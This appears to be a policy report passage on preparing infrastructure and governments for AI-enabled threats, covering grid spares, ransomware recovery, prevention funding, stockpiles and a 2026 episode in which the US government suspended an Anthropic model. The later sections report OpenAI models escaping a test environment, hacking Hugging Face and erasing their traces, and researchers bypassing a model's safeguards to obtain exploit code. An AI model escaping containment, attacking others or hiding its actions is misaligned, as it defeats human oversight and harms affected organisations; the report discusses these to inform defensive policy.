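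Utilities have installed so many transformer designs over the years that a reserve of generic ones would not work, says Frank Rusco of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government, in Federal News Network's *Here’s one step the Energy Department could execute to help insure grid*. He adds that a utility may have no spares at all. GAO's *Electricity Grid* (2023) found that the cost of buying and moving transformers prevents some utilities from keeping spares.

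Utilities can reduce the cost by sharing spares. The Department of Energy (2017) describes several sharing schemes and companies that proposed to rent out spares. Sharing works well for ordinary breakdowns, which rarely happen in many places at once, but less well for a coordinated attack. Five regions like the one above could share two spares if an attacker hit only one of them, but they would need ten if the attacker hit all five.

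An inspector should check that each spare transformer matches the voltage and connections at the site where the utility plans to use it. Some transformers weigh hundreds of tonnes, so the utility also needs a route with strong enough bridges and a contract with someone who can move one. Storing the spare beside the transformers it would replace would save on transport, but one attack could then destroy them all.

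### Starting from nothing

Most power stations need electricity to start. After a complete blackout, operators have to begin with a few plants that can start by themselves, often hydroelectric ones, and use them to start the rest. This is called a *black start*. Spain and Portugal had to do it on 28 April 2025, after a blackout that was not caused by a cyberattack, and most customers had power again by the next morning. France and Morocco helped by sending electricity across the border, which they might not be able to do if an attack hit them too.

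Computers can take much longer to restart than power stations. In May 2021 criminals encrypted about 80% of the Irish health service's systems. They handed over the key within a week without being paid, but the service took until September to restore all its servers because staff still had to clean and check thousands of machines.

A recovery plan can also depend on something the attack has made unavailable. Crowell & Moring point out that some industrial programs will not start until they have contacted a licence server. Staff may have saved the plan itself on a computer they can no longer use. Backups can be infected too, so the FBI advises operators to check them before use.

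An inspector can test all this by giving the staff a blank machine, with no internet connection and no help from the supplier, and timing how long they take to rebuild one vital system. They may use only the printed plan and the offline backups. If a hospital has promised to restore its records within 24 hours and the exercise takes four days, it has to improve the plan or stop making the promise. At a power station, the inspector should ask when the plant last started without outside electricity, and whether it has enough fuel on site to try more than once.

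### When one service depends on another

An operator can do all of this well and still fail because a service it depends on has failed. Water plants need electricity, and during the Texas blackout millions of people had to boil their water. Hospitals need water for treatments such as dialysis, which uses more than 100 litres a session. Payments depend on telecoms. In July 2022 a faulty update at the telecoms company Rogers stopped debit-card payments across Canada.

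The Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021 shows how an attack on office computers can disrupt fuel supplies. Criminals encrypted computers on the company's office network, including the billing system. There was no sign that they had reached the pipeline's controls, and the pipes and pumps were undamaged, but the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution. The pipeline carried almost half of the fuel used on the East Coast. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of petrol stations ran dry.

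Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) suggests that a key lapse at Colonial may have been inadequate planning for a manual shutdown and restart. It recommends following the US military, which plans three backups for essential systems such as communications. Three would be too many for most small utilities, but even one would help if it used a different phone network and supplier from the main system. Colonial also shows why operators should consider the billing computer when they list their vital systems.

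Backups can share a weakness that goes unnoticed until a crisis. The Australian guidance warns that operators will then compete for the same fuel, chemicals and repair specialists. For example, a hospital, a water plant and a telephone exchange might each have three days of diesel and a contract for priority deliveries. Each plan looks sound on its own, but they may fail on the fourth day if all three contracts are with the same supplier and it has only two lorries. A regional authority is more likely than any one operator to discover this, because it can read all the contracts together.

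### Being able to switch things off

Colonial's managers shut down their own pipeline because they feared something worse, and the shutdown caused most of the public harm. Governments could face a similar choice on a much larger scale. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers how they could respond to an AI system operating outside anyone's control. Stopping it might require shutting down data centres, communication networks or, in the worst case, electricity. Leaders who expect a shutdown to kill many people will hesitate to order one. Gruetzemacher argues that they are more likely to act when they need to if the country can get through a shutdown with manageable harm. His priorities are food, medicines and backup power.

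Smaller cases have already occurred. According to Small Wars Journal, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a testing environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Nobody had to turn off a network in response, and there is no direct evidence of how leaders would behave if they had to. But the reasoning is the same as for a single utility. A water company that can run in isolation loses little by disconnecting on suspicion, while one that cannot will be tempted to wait for proof.

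A shutdown that does less harm is also easier to order by mistake or for a bad reason. Governments have cut off the internet to silence protests, and one that knew its hospitals would keep working might do so more readily. A country that prepares to survive a shutdown would also need rules about who can order one and for how long.

The argument is more convincing for networks than for electricity. If water plants, hospitals and shops could work offline for weeks, a country could disconnect much of its internet for a few days without endangering most people. But cutting the power would soon use up the diesel that water plants and hospitals rely on, and operators would then have to restart the whole grid from nothing.

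## Winning money and law without a disaster, and keeping defences ready

A water plant that can run by hand needs money every year for drills, spare parts and staff. In most years nothing happens, and the politician who found the money has little to show for it. Healy and Malhotra (2009) calculated in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* that from 1985 to 2004 the US government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and only $195 million on preparing for disasters.

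### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra compared federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 US counties with votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They adjusted for national swings and looked at how each county's vote changed when disaster spending there changed. Comparing each county with itself removes the effect of lasting differences between counties, such as the greater risk of hurricanes on the coast.

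When a county received more relief money in the three years before an election, the president's party did better there. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.8 percentage points, and each extra vote cost about $27,000. Only direct payments to people, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, won votes. Neither relief for shared needs, such as clearing debris, nor preparedness spending had a measurable effect.

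Healy and Malhotra also estimated that a 1% rise in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the saving was $49.4 million. The extra spending was $6.7 million, which gives $7.37 saved per dollar in one cycle. Adding the savings in later cycles, with deductions for interest and wear, brings the total to about $15 per dollar.

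Given the study's standard error, the one-cycle saving could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. The figure leaves out lives saved, because the damage data cover only property and crops. But it is an average over projects that governments chose to fund, and an additional project would probably save less.

Voters may like prevention more than these election results suggest. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021. Asked to choose, 69% put prevention ahead of relief and 20% put relief first. They also judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention helped a governor about three times as much as spending more on relief. In state referendums since 1990, Americans approved 82% of the disaster prevention measures that legislatures had put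 on the ballot, compared with 75% of all measures put there by legislatures. Only 11 of these were on prevention, so the difference means little, but voters don't seem indifferent to prevention.

The two studies are compatible if voters approve of prevention but seldom hear about it. Gilens and colleagues told people what each governor had done, while real voters see relief lorries on television but don't notice a new drain. Politicians may also misjudge the public. 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* cites research that found legislators typically think people care more about relief than preparedness. The survey answers are weak evidence, since nobody had to pay the imaginary governor's taxes, but publicising prevention costs little.

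In the late 1990s, the US programme Project Impact gave 57 communities $500,000 to $1 million each to prepare for disasters, and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the change in the vote was 1.9 points better for the president's party in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme was credited with limiting the damage from that earthquake.

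### What a savings ratio leaves out

Advocates of prevention often quote ratios like the $15. PreventionWeb's *Natural hazard mitigation saves* (2019) summarises a set of estimates for American buildings and infrastructure:

| Measure | Saved per $1 spent |
|---|---:|
| Adopting model building codes | $11 |
| Federal grants for prevention | $6 |
| Strengthening existing private buildings | $4 |
| Building beyond the code | $4 |
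| Strengthening infrastructure | $4 |

These ratios come from floods, storms and earthquakes, which have long records. A ratio depends on how often the disaster happens. If a flood barrier saves $6 for every dollar spent where the chance of a flood is 1% a year, the same barrier saves 60 cents where the chance is 0.1%. Nobody knows the annual chance of an engineered epidemic, so an advocate who promises a finance ministry $15 for every dollar spent on AI-enabled threats is guessing.

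Whoever pays for prevention may also receive little of the saving, as with winter protection for Texas power plants. Similarly, an owner who strengthens a building shares the benefit with tenants, insurers and the government.

A ministry can still calculate a ratio for the ordinary benefits alone, which is enough to justify a no-regret measure.

### When success looks like waste

When a defence works, there is little damage, so people may conclude that the danger was never serious and become less willing to fund further work. This is called the *preparedness paradox*, and a familiar example is the repair of computer systems for the year 2000.

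People also lose interest after a disaster that did happen. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, but that can hardly explain such a large fall.

Officials can also use the paradox as an excuse, by claiming that every year without a disaster proves their programme works. Such a year is just as consistent with a useless defence or a threat that never existed, so officials need evidence that doesn't depend on a disaster. For instance, they can send test orders to DNA suppliers or count the real attacks that a defence stopped.

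Installing a defence in stages can also help test how well it works. Suppose a ministry can equip only 50 of 100 hospitals with new backups in the first year. If it chooses the 50 at random, it can compare how quickly hospitals with and without the new backups recover from ordinary ransomware. The ministry gives up little by doing this, because half of the hospitals would have had to wait anyway.

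### Six ways to pay before the disaster

A small defence measure can pass as part of a large bill that legislators already want. The 2021 US infrastructure law, which was mainly about things like roads and broadband, included $1 billion over four years for state and local cybersecurity. That money might never have passed as a separate bill. But the funding had an end date, and towns will still need to protect their computers after it runs out.

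Governments can also attach conditions to money that people already depend on. Since 2017, American hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, have had to keep an emergency plan and test it in exercises. Almost every hospital wants that income but, like the American policy on DNA screening, the rule applies only to those who take the money. The penalty can be too severe to use. Losing the money might close a small hospital, so inspectors have a reason to accept written plans as proof of readiness.

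A government can create a market for a safer product by buying it. In the mid-1980s, when carmakers were resisting airbags, the US government ordered about 5,000 Ford cars with airbags, and Ford then began selling cars with airbags to other customers. This approach fails when the buyer doesn't check what it is getting. The Pentagon required its contractors to protect sensitive data from the end of 2017 but mostly took their word for it. Two years later, its inspector general found that the contractors it audited were not consistently following the rules.

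Insurers have improved companies' security where official advice failed to. When ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, many insurers refused to cover companies that did not require a second proof of identity at login. Insurers can also price disaster scenarios, and making suppliers liable for flaws they neglect creates similar pressure. But insurers exclude the largest losses. In 2023 the Lloyd's of London insurance market began requiring its cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks. Liability also has limits, because a company worth $50 million cannot pay for $5 billion of damage.

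Donors can fund defences without waiting for a parliament to act. Since 2015, the non-profit Let's Encrypt, funded by companies and charities, has given websites free certificates that let them encrypt their connections. In about five years, the share of pages that Firefox users loaded over encrypted connections roughly doubled to more than 80%, although pressure from browser makers also helped. But donors can also withdraw quickly. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, a leading private funder of nuclear security work, announced that it would stop funding the field. A government that wants to keep a donor's project should agree in advance to take over the running costs if the project works.

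Finally, officials can have a law or spending plan ready to propose after a smaller incident, or after a disaster elsewhere. In January 2005, California's water department warned that weak levees threatened the state's Central Valley. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August, and in 2006 Californians approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control with 64% of the vote. For AI-enabled threats, the opportunity might come after an attack that leaves one hospital without its records for a week.

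Legislators in a hurry may also pass whatever proposals already exist. The Patriot Act, signed 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, included surveillance powers that officials had wanted for years. Publishing a draft before a crisis gives critics a chance to remove such provisions before there is pressure to pass it. An expiry date also forces legislators to reconsider the law later.

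### Ninety minutes to withdraw a model

In June 2026 the US government had to make an urgent decision about an AI model before it had agreed on a process for making such decisions. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for companies to consult the government before releasing frontier models (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). The order disclaimed any authority to license models (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*).

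A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also released Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of Project Glasswing partners. Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Officials called Anthropic on Friday 12 June. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A written order followed at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company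 had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was. A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness", and a source familiar with the calls said the company had brushed off the government's concerns. The source close to the company denied this. Officials also believed the bypass unlocked Mythos 5's full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the bypass exposed only minor flaws, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same ones. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also describes the abilities in Amazon's report as nothing new. The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic on this point, though most of it comes from Anthropic.

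On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and it lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company also agreed to look for security problems proactively, according to a letter from the commerce secretary described by DW. Meanwhile, the order had cut off defenders who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws.

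The order had the merit of being fast and reversible, and if the bypass really had unlocked the model's full abilities, 18 days without the model would have been a small loss. But the government could not have done the same with an open-weight model, and officials spent a Friday afternoon improvising answers they could have worked out months earlier.

| Question | What happened in June 2026 | What officials could prepare |
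|---|---|---|
| What evidence is enough? | A report from one company, with no agreed scale of severity | A published scale, and a quick check of whether weaker models can do the same |
| Who decides? | The Commerce Department, using export controls | A named official with a power set out in law |
| How much notice? | Reportedly 90 minutes | A period that depends on the severity |
| Who loses access? | Foreign nationals on paper, everyone in practice | Users of the dangerous function, while vetted defenders keep access |
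| How does it end? | Negotiation over 18 days | Conditions written into the order, and automatic expiry |

Anthropic has proposed a scale for the first of these questions. The scale would score a bypass on how far it takes users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could discover it. If weaker models can do the same things, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first measure. The idea is useful, but a government should not let the companies it would restrict write the final version.

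Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and fair law. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, wrote in a public post quoted by CyberScoop that the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues for options between inaction and a complete shutdown.

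The voluntary framework has so far given little clarity to companies, which cannot prepare for rules they haven't seen. The White House finished it in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models it covered or who was allowed to read it.

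### Standing tests for dangerous biology

SecureBio fears that a similar surprise in biology would be harder to handle. A model that breaks into a test network can clearly hack, but biological ability is more likely to grow gradually, so officials could disagree about whether a model had become dangerous.

SecureBio proposes having tests running before the argument starts. Any model the government buys or uses would need an independent biological evaluation. Developers who submitted their models and fixed the problems found would get some protection from lawsuits. Evaluators would run the same tests in the same way each time, so that scores could be compared across models. By default, companies would withhold advanced biological abilities from users whose identity they had not verified.

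The purchasing rule is the easiest part to adopt, because a government can set conditions on what it buys. Legal protection is riskier, because a company could pass weak tests and then escape responsibility for harm the tests missed. The access rule cannot work for open-weight models. SecureBio also develops such tests, so it would benefit from a requirement to use them.

Better tests would have given officials better evidence in June, but governments still have to settle who should decide and what to do next, as SecureBio acknowledges. Governments also need to know how well test scores predict what people can do in a laboratory, which the 2025 trial of beginners left in doubt.

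### What companies have to report

Current AI laws help society prepare mainly by requiring developers to report incidents. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish their safety plans and to report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will generally require reports within 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

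If incidents are reported quickly, a health ministry could learn that attackers have started using a new capability. But most of the incidents California's law covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but it doesn't cover every near miss, even though a government could learn from near misses without anyone being hurt.

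When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, hundreds of AI agents worked together and then tried to erase the traces, according to *The people building the most powerful AI* (Carson, 2026). Two outside groups investigated, but only because OpenAI allowed it, and within limits it set. Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wants companies to report serious incidents in internal training and testing, preserve the logs and give auditors guaranteed access. In October, his group also proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

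These reporting duties fall on AI developers, not on the hospitals and water plants that an attacker might hit. They also don't require governments to act on a report, for example by warning operators or releasing masks. Bengio and colleagues call for shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyberattacks, but add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. In those cases, companies needed stronger reasons to use those methods.

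### Defences that decay

A government can fund and buy the right defence and still not have it when an attack comes. During the 2009 flu pandemic, the US national stockpile sent out about 85 million N95 respirators and never fully replaced them. Its managers had a limited budget and gave priority to drugs against threats such as anthrax, which hospitals had no reason to buy. In early 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million usable respirators. Officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year. At that rate, the stock would have lasted little more than a day.

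In 2006, California spent over $200 million on three mobile hospitals, 50 million respirators and other supplies. Five years later, during a budget crisis, it stopped paying for their upkeep, which saved less than $6 million a year, or about 3% of the purchase price. By the time COVID-19 arrived, the state had lost most of the value of the purchase, because it no longer had the mobile hospitals and its remaining respirators were past their expiry dates.

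Hospitals can prevent some of this waste by using the oldest stock first. Suppose a country's hospitals use 20 million respirators a year, and each keeps for five years. The country can then hold up to 100 million without throwing any away, provided the hospitals take all their supplies from the stockpile and the government replaces what they use. This doesn't work for a smallpox vaccine or a spare transformer, which nobody uses in a normal year, so those need their own replacement budget.

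BioWatch had the opposite problem. The US government kept paying for it without knowing whether it would work. Since 2003 the programme has drawn air through filters in more than 30 cities to detect biological attacks. Workers collect the filters by hand, and a laboratory result can come as late as 36 hours after a release. By 2014 the system had produced about 150 positive results, none from an attack. Some came from harmless relatives of the germs it was meant to detect.

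The government cancelled an automated replacement for the existing detectors in 2014. In 2015 government auditors found that the Department of Homeland Security lacked reliable information about what the existing detectors could do, but the department kept them running. Some detection may be better than none, and the programme gave local health officials a reason to plan together. But without a standard for the detectors to meet, nobody could say when to repair the system, replace it or spend the money on something else.

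### A readiness checklist

An inspector, journalist or member of parliament can use five checks to judge whether a defence exists in practice as well as on paper.

| Check | Good evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced exercises | The staff on duty kept the service running in a drill they did not expect | Managers choose the day and the team |
| Measured recovery times | A timed result from the past year, compared with the target | A figure copied from a supplier's contract |
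| Replacement dates | An expiry date for every item, with money set aside to replace it | A list of what was bought |
| A named budget holder | One official with a yearly budget for upkeep | A grant that paid only for the purchase |
| A rule for ending the measure | A written test result that would trigger repair, replacement or closure | Officials count a year without an attack as success |

The US national mask stockpile would have failed the check on replacement dates years before COVID-19, and California's would have failed the budget check from 2011 onward. BioWatch had money and staff but no adequate rule for deciding whether the program should continue.

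An unannounced exercise in a hospital could harm patients, so the inspector can start with one ward, keep the normal system running in the background and let a senior nurse stop the drill. A timed rebuild on a blank machine carries less risk.

The rule for ending a measure is the hardest to get officials to accept, since they may lose their budget if they admit failure. A government can reduce that fear by promising to keep spending the money on defences against the same threat. If a detector misses more than a set share of test samples two years in a row, for example, its budget could go to sewage monitoring or another defence that performs better. An outside body should run the tests, and the government should set the pass mark before anyone sees the results.
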